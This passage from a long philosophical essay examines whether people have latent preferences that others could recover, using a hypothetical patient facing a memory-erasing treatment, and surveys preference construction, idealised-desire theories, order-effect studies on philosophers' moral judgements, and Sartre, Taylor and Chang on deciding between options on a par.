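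Participants eventually learned most of the values. They reversed some choices early on, then sampled less and settled into a routine, even though they were still losing points by not trying some good fruits. Suppose bread is worth 65 points and a fruit is worth 75, but a participant guesses that the fruit is worth 55. She will keep buying bread, losing 10 points each time, and never discover her mistake. If she instead guesses 75 for a fruit worth 55, she will try it and correct her guess. Participants therefore became too pessimistic, on average, about what they had not tried.

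The results show that a stable choice may rest on a guess nobody has checked, but they cannot show that people have such values in real life, because the experimenters supplied the values. A stable choice can also result from an earlier influence. Adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others tends to make the better of those two more popular. In the two experiments of *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, this effect persisted in a later choice.

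### Preferences for things that do not exist yet

Simonson (2007) thinks that researchers have exaggerated how much people construct their preferences. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, he argues that many experiments use odd tasks and exploit people's difficulty in judging absolute values, such as a keyboard's worth in dollars. He believes that people also have *inherent preferences*, which make them receptive to some things and not others, even things nobody has invented yet. These preferences matter most when people experience something directly, as when a shopper lies down on a pillow and finds it suits him.

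Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agree but would rather speak of dispositions. A child who has never eaten chocolate may have a disposition towards sweet food, and will prefer chocolate to broccoli as soon as she tastes both. It would be strange to say she had a preference about chocolate before she tasted it. Similarly, people may have wanted lifelike video games long before they saw a controller that responded to their movements.

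They describe a model by Tversky and Simonson that combines the two influences. For an option x chosen from a set S,

overall appeal = v(x) + θ × g(x, S),

where v(x) is what the person brings to the choice, g(x, S) is the effect of the other options, and θ is the weight of that effect. A single choice reflects only the total. Kivetz and colleagues accordingly admit that it is hard to test whether a preference was inherent. Simonson's pillow may have matched a dormant preference, or the shop may have influenced him without his noticing.

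*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), another reply to Simonson, argues that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear and that constructed preferences can also be stable. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe a compromise in which people construct preferences mainly when they are new to a kind of choice. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. Elena's dispositions towards independence, Daniel and staying alive all bear on the treatment, but they conflict with one another, whereas the child's liking for sweetness favours chocolate over broccoli.

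### Correcting a person's choices

Latent preferences would also be an attractive standard for people who choose for others. A proxy could give someone what she would have chosen without her mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, and find it in much of behavioural economics.

One of their examples is a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed estimating how much the patient overweights small probabilities and how much more weight she gives to losses than to equal gains. The doctor would then correct the patient's answers for both effects and follow the resulting preferences.

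This works well when we know what the mistake is. Someone who pays more than she needs to for the same electricity has almost certainly made one. The mistake is harder to identify in an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while others who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from the data whether the first figure is too high or the second too low. In Elena's case, removing the extra weight of losses might mean deciding that her horror at losing her marriage should count for less.

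Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized this approach in *Nudge*, describe mistakes as choices people would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test the idea with an imaginary cafeteria customer, Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect reasoning and willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would taste and what the fruit would do for his health, but he may still have no reason to rank one above the other. If so, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent. If we insist that a rational person must have a ranking, SuperReasoner will have to invent one, and that ranking could hardly be called latent in Joe.

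Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden conclude that preference purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, a flawless chooser with complete preferences trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They know of no psychological theory that explains how such an agent would form its preferences.

Hausman (2016) replies in *On the Econ within* that purification needs no such agent. Consider a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets every binge. She would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational, and we can say so without supposing that she has a second chooser inside her. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops this reply by defining purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes were consistent with one another.

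This answers the psychological objection, but more than one preference can be consistent. A student could consistently value the mug at $3 or at $7. Hausman's example is easy because the woman's knowledge, concern and regret all support choosing the fruit, but Elena could consistently want the treatment or refuse it.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not require a hidden ranking. It leaves two options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict. If one student gave both of the median valuations, the rule would rank the mug above $2 and below $10, but would not rank it against $5. Bernheim and Rangel tell a planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". Infante and colleagues call the rule rather unhelpful unless someone first excludes suspect choices. The rule may still be accurate in leaving the mug and $5 unranked, because there may be no fact about whether the student prefers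 the mug to $5. But Elena's doctor has to choose, because waiting more than a few days would let her die.

### A true self with no answer

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman rejected Plott's hypothesis but defended a view that looks much like it. In 1996 he objected that Plott explained people's errors but took their rational choices for granted, which he compared to studying only optical illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day, so a good theory has to explain both the errors and the correct judgments.

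Yet Kahneman also supported Sunstein and Thaler. The economist Robert Sugden asked him about this by email in February 2015 and published the exchange in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden 2024). Kahneman answered that people often feel that some choices express their "true self" better than others. Most would trust a choice they made calmly over one they made while excited, and someone who saves nothing may feel that her true self wants to save. The person herself decides which situation suits the choice, so nobody else has to impose a standard of rationality on her.

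Kahneman gave the example of a theatregoer who has lost either her ticket or the same amount in cash. People who considered the lost ticket first often said they would not buy another, but would still buy one if they had lost the cash. Those who considered the lost cash first said they would buy a ticket in both cases. Kahneman inferred that people see their answer about the cash as closer to what they really want. He described this as an informal observation, so it is suggestive at most.

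In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain rescue. A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of this group, 78% chose the gamble. The two pairs of programmes have the same outcomes, because saving 200 of the 600 means letting 400 die.

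Kahneman told Sugden that people were "dumbfounded" when they saw that they had given conflicting answers to two descriptions of the same problem. They had no strong feeling that either description revealed their true preference, and he wrote that "there are some choice problems for which the true self has no answer". He thought that their moral emotions were responding to the change, lives saved or lost, and not to the outcome itself.

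None of the other proposals identifies a stable preference between the programmes. Practice would not help much, because nobody can learn from watching 200 people survive whether saving them for certain was worth more than the chance of saving everybody. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves the programmes unranked. The answers could be purified by counting expected deaths, which makes the programmes equal, because a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average. But someone who is dumbfounded by the choice is not necessarily indifferent. If she were, she should prefer the certain rescue once it saved 201 people instead of 200, and it is doubtful that she would.

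Sugden also doubts Kahneman's easier cases, because they depend on people having stable views about which situation reveals their true self. A woman might say while calm that her calm self is the real one, and say the opposite when she is in love. Kahneman accepted that his view relied on latent preferences of a kind, but said they were only "less unreasonable than some alternatives" and need not be complete or consistent. Sugden still finds the idea of a true self problematic. But both agree that a person may have no preference to recover, and for an uncovered case that matters more than their disagreement.

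The doctors could also describe Elena's treatment in two ways. They could tell her that it would save her life and leave her first 54 years intact, or that it would take away her husband and everything she had done since she was 54. The treatment is a gain compared with dying, but a terrible loss compared with her life before the infection. She might recognise one description as her own view of her situation. Or she might be dumbfounded, in which case more careful questioning would not uncover her answer.

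### Tastes learned by sampling and choices made once

Someone who wants to know whether she likes celeriac can eat some, remember how it tasted and choose differently next time. Elena can't learn this way, because she would end up either dead or without the memories she would need for the comparison. Delaney and colleagues found that people were less likely to learn the value of a fruit if it appeared rarely or they had fewer rounds to play. She would face the choice about treatment only once, and would have no later chance to use what she had learned.

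Their finding about pessimism doesn't show that life after the treatment would probably be better than Elena would expect. The participants became pessimistic because they tried the fruits that looked good and corrected those guesses, but never corrected their guesses about the fruits that looked bad. Nobody has corrected any of Elena's guesses about losing a decade, so she could just as easily be too hopeful.

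Experience can still teach lessons that carry over to new choices. In a 2003 experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, people who had lost money through preference reversals also became more consistent about imaginary lotteries with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly by putting lower prices on long shots. They had learned to price lotteries carefully, but not how much they wanted to see a bear. Elena's experience may likewise have taught her to distrust decisions she made in fear, but she had never had to choose between her marriage and her life.

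## What a better-informed version of the person would want

We can imagine a version of Elena who tries life without the last ten years and then goes back, though the real Elena never could. Many philosophers think a person's real values are what she would want if she were better informed, more reflective or more consistent. Imagining her this way is called *idealisation*. A proxy who asks what a patient would have chosen usually imagines her much as she was, but idealisation may change her a great deal.

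Sobel gives two examples that make the idea attractive. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Another person has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. The pineapple example is closer to Elena's case, because it shows that someone with no preference now might have one if she knew more.

### Versions of the idea

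Richard Brandt (1979) held that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the relevant facts are those available to the science of the person's day, and the person must be alert and free of doubt when considering them. The notes raise the questions of why facts that science has yet to establish shouldn't count, and whether exposure to the truth really corrects desires.

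*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt's rule that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeatedly picturing the relevant facts "would actually diminish it". Elena's horror at forgetting Daniel might fade after she had pictured it fifty times. That might show that the horror rested on a mistake, or only that people grow numb to anything they picture that often.

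Peter Railton (1986) treats the informed self as an adviser. On his account, Elena's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking Elena would want her actual self to want. This matters because the two selves have different needs. In one of Railton's examples, a sick traveller craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. His informed self, who isn't ill, would want him to want water or another clear drink.

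In David Lewis's version, first published in 1989, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions (*Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis, 1999). For Lewis, to value something is to want to desire it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes does not value them. Lewis's ideal conditions require imagining the thing fully and accurately, but not knowing every fact.

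Michael Smith adds a demand for coherence. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she had no false beliefs, knew all the relevant facts and had desires that fitted together as well as possible. He expects that everyone who met these conditions would want the same things for someone in her circumstances. Smith (1989) had earlier said that he wanted to explain moral rightness, whereas Lewis wanted to explain value in general.

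In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, a version of this idea for a very powerful AI. The AI would predict what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for people's predicted wishes to block an action than to bring one about.

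| Version | How the imagined person differs | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | She has repeatedly and vividly considered the facts available in her day | The desires that survive |
| Railton | She is fully informed and reasons without error | What she would want her actual self to want |
| Lewis | She can imagine the options fully and accurately | What she would want to desire |
| Smith | She knows the relevant facts and her desires are coherent | What she would want herself to do, which every fully rational person would agree on |
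| Yudkowsky | She knows more, thinks faster and is closer to the person she wishes she were | Wishes on which people's improved versions agree |

These theories combine discovery and construction. Marta could be wrong about what a better-informed Elena would want, so she has something to discover. But on most of these theories, the better-informed Elena's own conclusion would be right because she had reached it in the proper way, not because she had discovered something. In *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, Jaffro objects that this treats judging a moral reason too much like seeing a colour, since a responsible person reaches a view by weighing several moral considerations.

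### Whether one mind could compare the lives

To rank two lives, the informed self has to know what each would be like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994), Sobel argued that this makes the approach unworkable. Following the reconstruction in *Against utilitarianism*, one can set out the argument like this:

1. The informed self must know accurately what each possible life would be like for the person.
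2. Some of this knowledge comes only from experience.
3. If she lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, her memories would change what the later ones were like.
4. If she forgot each life before starting the next, her verdicts at different stages could conflict, and nothing would show which was right.
5. So no single informed self can rank all the lives.

Sobel illustrates the third step with first kisses. Someone who had experienced several possible first kisses could no longer find out what another first kiss would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

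Elena's choice is an unusually literal example. Her informed self would have to forget Daniel to know what life after the treatment is like, but then she wouldn't know what the treatment had taken away. She could live without the memories for a year and then recover them. But she would then look back on that year knowing whom she had failed to recognise, and her grief might be quite unlike anything she had felt at the time.

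*Against utilitarianism* rejects the first step, arguing that no way of judging lives could meet a standard that allows no error. A reader's comment below it compares a day with a good book to a day of beatings by angry baboons, and nobody needs a perfect judge to rank those. Anton Tupa, whose thesis it also discusses, denies that a judge must take up a life's point of view to assess it. These replies work for easy comparisons. Elena's is harder because she doesn't know how it feels to have lost those years, and knowing that may be what would settle the question.

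Connie Rosati raised related doubts, which Norlin (1995) reviews. Someone who chooses between a life of close sympathy with others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing what sort of person to become. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she has the right character for it. Rosati argues that a judge who could appreciate both would have to change so easily that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

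Rosati also doubts that a person's better-informed self would have any authority. A tactless woman's better-informed self would need empathy to understand how her remarks hurt her friends. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what that self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary version of her loves it.

Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such a judge is hard to imagine, and that a theory could instead require the judge to know everything the person is *capable* of knowing. Rosati also complains that the theory ties people to their current motives even when those motives conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu answers this in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting ideals among the motives. Norlin's weaker standard seems right for Elena. Although she couldn't live both lives, she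 could spend a year meeting people who had lost a decade, but someone would have to decide whom she met and in what order.

### How to present the facts

J. David Velleman argued in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988) that what an informed person would want also depends on how she receives her information. Facts have to come in some form, such as a story, a film or a list, and two equally accurate presentations can lead someone to want different things.

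Suppose Elena watches a film about a man who has lost ten years of memory. If it opens with his wife weeping in a corridor and ends with their second wedding, Elena might leave wanting the treatment. If the same scenes ran in reverse order, she might leave dreading it. Brandt asks for the most vivid presentation, but both versions are vivid, so that doesn't settle which order to use. Showing her both would not obviously help, because one would have to come last.

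### Why idealise at all

A *subjectivist* about well-being thinks that things are good for a person because of her own attitudes. *Why idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) argues against subjectivists who appeal to idealised desires, such as those she would have if she were better informed. Enoch's comparison with a watch, which nobody would bother to clean if its reading determined the time, is part of this longer argument. Subjectivists have a natural reason to rely on a person's actual desires, so switching to idealised ones only because they give more plausible answers looks arbitrary.

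Enoch considers the reply that people who are unsure what would be good for them try to imagine the options more fully, and that idealisation merely copies this. He thinks people do this because they believe there is an independent fact to find. He concedes that his objection does not work against someone who calls that belief a mistake and offers idealisation as a replacement.

Besides his ice-cream test, Sobel replies that if a desire would vanish once the person knew what an option was like, it is, in a sense, a desire for something else. If Elena refused because she wrongly pictured herself waking as a stranger to her own children, she would be refusing a different treatment from the one offered. Sobel also points out that full information would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted to rig a theory, since it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. He still considers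 informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being, despite his earlier objection.

His reply justifies correcting a person's understanding of her options, but not making her calmer, more empathetic or more consistent. Most versions of the theory make at least one of those three changes.

### Carlsmith's three-way choice

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had leaned towards idealising subjectivism, argued in 2021 that its defenders have no satisfactory way to choose the idealisation procedure. He begins by imagining a robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written the goal "maximise paperclips" into a particular place in its code. They could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check that the goal was still there.

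People have no place in their heads where their values are stored. We therefore can't require that idealisation leave Elena's values unchanged, because on this theory her values *are* whatever comes out at the end. We also can't require that it find the right answer, because there isn't one until the procedure has determined it. Yet some procedures are clearly unacceptable, such as brainwashing, which could make Elena want only to eat bricks. Carlsmith considers three ways to tell good procedures from bad ones.

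One procedure may be best whatever Elena's attitudes are, which would make it a neutral standard. Full information is the most promising candidate, because someone who had it would have nothing left to learn. But if the facts Elena knows now don't settle how to weigh her marriage against her life, the rest of the facts may not either. We would have to add rules for resolving the conflict, such as how far a simple principle may override a strong intuition, or whether she should decide when she is calm or when she is emotional. Each rule favours some values over others, so the standard would contain hidden value judgements.

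One could borrow rules that work in science, such as preferring simpler theories, which have often turned out to be true. Carlsmith asks why those rules should apply where there is no independent truth to find. He also has a less precise worry that a mind that knew all the facts would be too alien to speak for anyone. For example, few owners deciding whether to put down their dog would defer to a godlike being that had once been the dog.

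Perhaps the right procedure is the one Elena actually favours. But she may be as torn about procedures as she is about the treatment. Telling her to use the best procedure wouldn't help, just as people who disagree about which voting method is best can't settle it by agreeing to use the best one. And if we asked her which procedure she trusted, her answer might depend on something irrelevant, such as the weather.

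Even if she did have a clear view about procedures, it is unclear why that view should overrule her love for Daniel, since both are attitudes she has. She could also be wrong about procedures. Someone might favour a procedure that locked in his present beliefs before he had learned anything, and we could not call that a mistake under this approach.

**Her idealised attitudes.** We could say that he wouldn't choose that procedure if he were better informed. But then we need a procedure for making him better informed, which is what we were trying to choose. One might require only that a procedure P approve of itself:

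Elena, after undergoing P, would choose P.

Too many procedures pass this test. An hour of raw feeling might convince Elena that first reactions are the honest ones, while a year of reflection might convince her that only slow judgements count. She would then endorse whichever procedure she had gone through, even if one led her to refuse treatment and the other to accept it. Brainwashing could also pass, if it convinced her that brainwashing was a good way to form values.

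Adding further checks doesn't help either, because more could always be added. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies approving every step, but he could also ask for a hundred copies or a billion years.

### The novel that makes egoists

Carlsmith's test case is a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it.

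If the neutral standard is full information, perhaps she could learn everything about the novel from a summary, without being changed by reading it. To choose between the summary and the real experience, we have to decide whether the novel's effect is insight or a kind of brainwashing. Her actual attitudes conflict, because she wants to remain an altruist but is not used to avoiding books. Her idealised attitudes depend on whether she has already read the novel. She would be glad of either choice afterwards, as an egoist if she had read it and as an altruist if she had not.

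Carlsmith considers whether it would help to distrust any influence that could have persuaded her of anything. This rule would exclude a hypnotist who can make people believe whatever he likes. But it would also exclude growing up in a family, since most people come to love whichever family they have. It might allow the novel, because the novel's influence depends on its ideas about altruism. The rule is therefore a poor guide both to which influences to distrust and to which to trust.

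Idealisation can sometimes give an answer despite the three-way argument. For example, a better-informed Elena would want a sober surgeon whether or not she had read the novel. But the argument shows that when acceptable procedures disagree, a defender of the theory can choose between them only by adding a value judgement, trusting one of Elena's conflicting attitudes or reasoning in a circle.

### Order effects in philosophers' judgements

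Whether acceptable procedures give different answers is partly an empirical question. If the order in which someone considers the same cases changes her verdicts, her reflection is *path-dependent*, at least for a while. Philosophers ought to be among the least prone to this. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

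Each participant rated two cases on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In both, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar, but one person dies as a result. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. The table shows how many people gave both cases the same rating.

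| Participants and cases | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Most of the change came from the Switch case. Its average rating was 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it after one of the others, while Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. People who had just condemned pushing a man to his death judged the switch more harshly. The ethics specialists seem worse than other philosophers, but this comparison included only 99 of them and the difference was not statistically significant.

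Half the participants were told to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and imagine variants of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who reported having a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected.

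The same participants also considered disasters like the disease in Tversky and Kahneman's example, and their answers support Velleman's point about presentation. In the first such case they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but 32% did when they were described as lives saved. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers.

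This is good evidence of path dependence over a minute or two, but reflection in Smith's or Yudkowsky's sense would last far longer. Participants also judged each case as it came, and nobody showed them the other order and asked them to reconsider.

An effect on people's principles would be more worrying, because someone who accepts a principle may use it to judge many later cases. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases affected which principles philosophers later endorsed. For example, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46% after the other. On this doctrine, it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. The 2015 experiment failed to replicate the difference, with 59% and 62%, but too few philosophers repeated the original conditions to rule the effect out.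 So the evidence that order affects verdicts on single cases is strong, but the evidence that it affects the principles people draw from them is weak.

### Whether reflection converges

Defenders of idealisation can hope that such differences disappear with enough reflection. A simple invented model shows what this would require. Let w be the weight a better-informed Elena gives to her marriage, from 0 to 1, starting at ½. Each talk with Daniel moves w halfway to 1, and each meeting with someone who has rebuilt a life after memory loss moves it halfway to 0. After one of each,

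Daniel first: ½ → ¾ → ⅜

Daniel last: ½ → ¼ → ⅝.

She might accept the treatment at ⅜ and refuse it at ⅝. More conversations wouldn't settle the matter. If she kept alternating between Daniel and the other meetings, w would approach ⅔ after each talk with Daniel and ⅓ after each of the others, so the latest conversation would always matter, even once her starting point no longer did. If she instead gave every conversation equal weight, w would be the share of them that were with Daniel, and their order would make no difference. Whether reflection converges can therefore depend on how people combine what they learn, and we can't find out whether it does by defining the ideal more carefully.

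Researchers could get some evidence by giving randomly assigned groups the same books, arguments and meetings in different orders over several months. They could then measure what share of the variation in verdicts lies between groups, as Tufano did with the vinegar drink. That share should fall if reflection brings the groups' verdicts closer together, and stay high or grow if early influences last.

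The groups could then exchange reasons, to see whether people who had reached different views came to regard one way of reaching them as a mistake. The choices would have to be unfamiliar, because people may agree about familiar ones just by keeping the views they started with. The experiment could also vary the method, with some people reflecting alone and others debating. It couldn't show what would happen after a thousand years, but if the gaps widened over several months, there would be much less reason to hope for convergence.

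Even if people all reached the same answer after reflection, that wouldn't prove the answer was right. Carlsmith imagines an idea so seductive that everyone who reflects for long enough accepts it, whatever route they take. Researchers could partly check for this by removing one influence at a time and seeing whether people still agreed.

The other reply is that some indeterminacy is harmless. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares well-being with baldness. A good definition of "bald" need not classify every head, and if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable. Carlsmith agrees that much could still be settled, since none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. Coherent extrapolated volition also tolerates some indeterminacy, because the AI acts only where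 people's wishes agree.

This is a reasonable defence of the theory, and it is enough to rule out a drunk surgeon or a painful and useless operation. But idealisation seemed promising for Elena because it might supply a preference where she had none, and it can't do that if her informed selves disagree about the treatment. Carlsmith concludes that a person has to decide partly for herself which of her possible selves to follow. Elena can't do this while she is unconscious, and her doctors have only a few days.

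## Answers a person makes by deciding

When every sensible way of working out what someone values leaves two answers possible, she can still decide between them. Some philosophers think that by deciding, she helps to settle what she values rather than just guessing at it.

### Sartre's student

The best-known example comes from the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. During the German occupation of France, one of his students had to choose between leaving to join the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The student wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his father was inclined to collaborate, and the student was all his mother now lived for. He would certainly help her by staying. Leaving would serve a much larger cause, but he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or spend the war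 filling in forms.

Sartre argues that no moral doctrine could decide whether his student should stay with his mother or leave to join the fighters. Christian doctrine required him to love his neighbour, but that might mean his mother or the people fighting for him. Kant's ethics forbade him to treat anyone as a means, but he risked treating the fighters that way if he stayed and his mother that way if he left. The student then turned to his feelings, and said he would stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else. Sartre objects that only staying could show that his love was that strong, so he couldn't use its strength to decide. Advice wouldn't help either, because anyone who consults a priest in the Resistance rather than a collaborator has already chosen what kind of advice to get. Sartre's answer was, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

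Sartre's argument depends on the claim that there is no love apart from loving deeds, which is hard to accept. His student surely loved his mother before deciding whether to stay with her, and would have gone on loving her if he had left for England. It is more plausible that he loved her and longed to avenge his brother, but that nothing in him yet determined which mattered more.

The philosopher Charles Taylor used Sartre's example of the student against him in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977). If people created their values by choosing, the student could have ended his dilemma by declaring that his mother had no claim on him. He was torn because he couldn't do that. On Taylor's view, a decision may settle which of two claims takes priority, but both claims must exist before the decision.

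### Putting a value into words

Taylor thinks people often have only an unclear sense of what matters to them, and that they partly shape it when they put it into words. One of his examples is a man who eats too many rich cakes. The man may say the cakes aren't worth it, because they ruin his health and deprive him of other pleasures. Or he may say it is degrading to have so little control over his appetite. If he comes to accept the second description, what he wants will change slightly. A pill that made cakes harmless would have solved his original problem, but it wouldn't help his self-respect.

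A person can still be wrong about himself. He may talk about dignity because it sounds better than admitting that he is vain about his figure. Taylor holds that a description can distort the unclear sense it is meant to express, and that people sometimes have to try again. So putting a value into words helps to make it, but even a sincere person can choose the wrong words.

This seems a fair account of how people often come to know their own minds, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. If Elena woke, she might say that her marriage mattered because of the life she and Daniel had built, which the treatment would erase for her. Or she might say that what mattered was keeping Daniel from being left alone, which the treatment would do. Either answer could be true to what she had felt for years.

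### Neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a different account of what deciding adds. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang (2009) argues that some reasons come from outside our will, while others are reasons because we make them so. She thinks reasons sometimes really do run out, and cites Taylor in connection with the opposing view that they only seem to run out because nobody has fully spelled them out.

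To show how, Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, starts with dessert. A woman tastes some apple pie and some lemon sorbet and finds that neither tastes better to her. As with the extra month of memory in Elena's case, a small improvement can test whether she likes them equally. Whipped cream may clearly improve the pie and still not make it taste better to her than the sorbet. Let A be the plain pie, A+ the pie with cream and B the sorbet. The *small-improvement argument* then runs:

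1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equally good.

Every step has to compare the desserts in the same respect, here how they taste to the woman now. Chang picks taste because the woman is the authority on it, so the trouble can't be that she lacks information. Someone choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches is likewise the authority on which she would find more painful.

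Many philosophers conclude that such options cannot be compared. Chang proposes instead that they are *on a par*, a fourth way two things can compare. There is a real difference in value between them, but it doesn't favour either one.

| How A compares with B | Does the difference favour one of them? | Is the size of the difference above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes, A | Yes |
| Worse | Yes, B | Yes |
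| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

This can happen when two options are very different in kind but roughly as good overall. Chang compares them to two essays that both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed and the other solid but unadventurous.

Step 3 is the weak point. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang names ten philosophers, including Robert Sugden, who explain hard cases by indeterminacy. On this kind of view, it may be neither true nor false that A+ is better than B. Chang objects that it would then be rational to settle the matter any way one liked, so the choice would not be hard. But a choice can also be hard because of what one has to give up, even if the comparison is indeterminate. Indeterminacy therefore remains a possible explanation, and the argument doesn't establish that the desserts are on a par.

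### Picking, drifting and committing

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish *choosing* an option because something about it favours it over the rest from *picking* one when nothing does. A shopper in front of two identical cans of soup has a reason to take a can but no reason to take the left one rather than the right, so she picks.

Chang imagines someone torn between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist, who has looked into both so thoroughly that she is practically certain her reasons don't settle the matter. Chang thinks it would be a mistake for this person to just pick one, since it still seems sensible to keep deliberating. If she were torn in the same way between chicken pot pie and roast squab, she should just order one. Chang denies that the importance of a career explains the difference, because in both cases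 the person has already weighed all her reasons. Chang thinks people can *create* a reason by deliberating further, and that they do so when a choice bears on who they are, as the choice of dinner might for a great chef.

A person creates such a reason by *committing* herself to something an option offers. If the would-be trapeze artist commits herself to the thrill of performing, the thrill counts for more than it did before, and she may now have most reason to join the circus. Or she may *drift*, for instance by taking whichever job her parents would prefer, without committing herself to anything about it. Chang considers this rational too.

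In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) imagines Harry lying in hospital, heavily sedated, with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight. A woman who is casually involved with him may think that emptying it is the nurses' job, but if she commits herself to him, she may see the full bedpan as a reason to empty it herself. She need not have promised him anything, and he need not know about her commitment. Her commitment is also more than an intention, since intending to give Harry a kidney doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to do so. Chang compares commitment to stipulating what a word means. Someone who decides that "glig" will mean "clearly written, interesting, and insightful" thereby gives it that meaning.

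If Elena woke and said yes to the treatment, her doctors couldn't tell from the word alone whether she had committed herself, drifted or picked. Under Chang's theory, those three answers have very different standing.

### Whether a decision can justify itself

Chang argues that people can create reasons by an act of will, but only within the limits of the reasons they already have, so they cannot justify just anything. The philosopher Gerald Cohen had objected to Christine Korsgaard, who traces all such reasons to the will, that a Mafioso could then will himself a reason to murder his rival. Chang replies that the reasons people already have rule out creating a reason to murder.

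That is a good answer about the Mafioso, but it does not meet the objection in the cases Chang's theory is meant for. Whether the woman commits herself to philosophy or to the circus, she may then have most reason to pursue what she chose. Chang would accept this, since she thinks people are free to shape themselves wherever their other reasons run out. It is also less worrying than the brainwashing whose victim came to approve of it, because reasons the woman did not create have already ruled out the terrible options. But if either commitment would have been right once she had made it, neither could have been the answer she was looking for.

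The view also faces a charge of double counting, because the thrill of performing was already a reason to join the circus and had not settled the matter. Chang herself complains that the philosopher Joseph Raz risks counting a reason twice when he lets a person's will decide between a pear and a banana. She defends her own view by arguing that one fact can provide two reasons if they have different sources, just as one apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force. But physicists can detect those forces separately. All we can observe of the second reason is that the woman now treats the thrill as more important, and someone who doubts that wills create reasons could explain that too.

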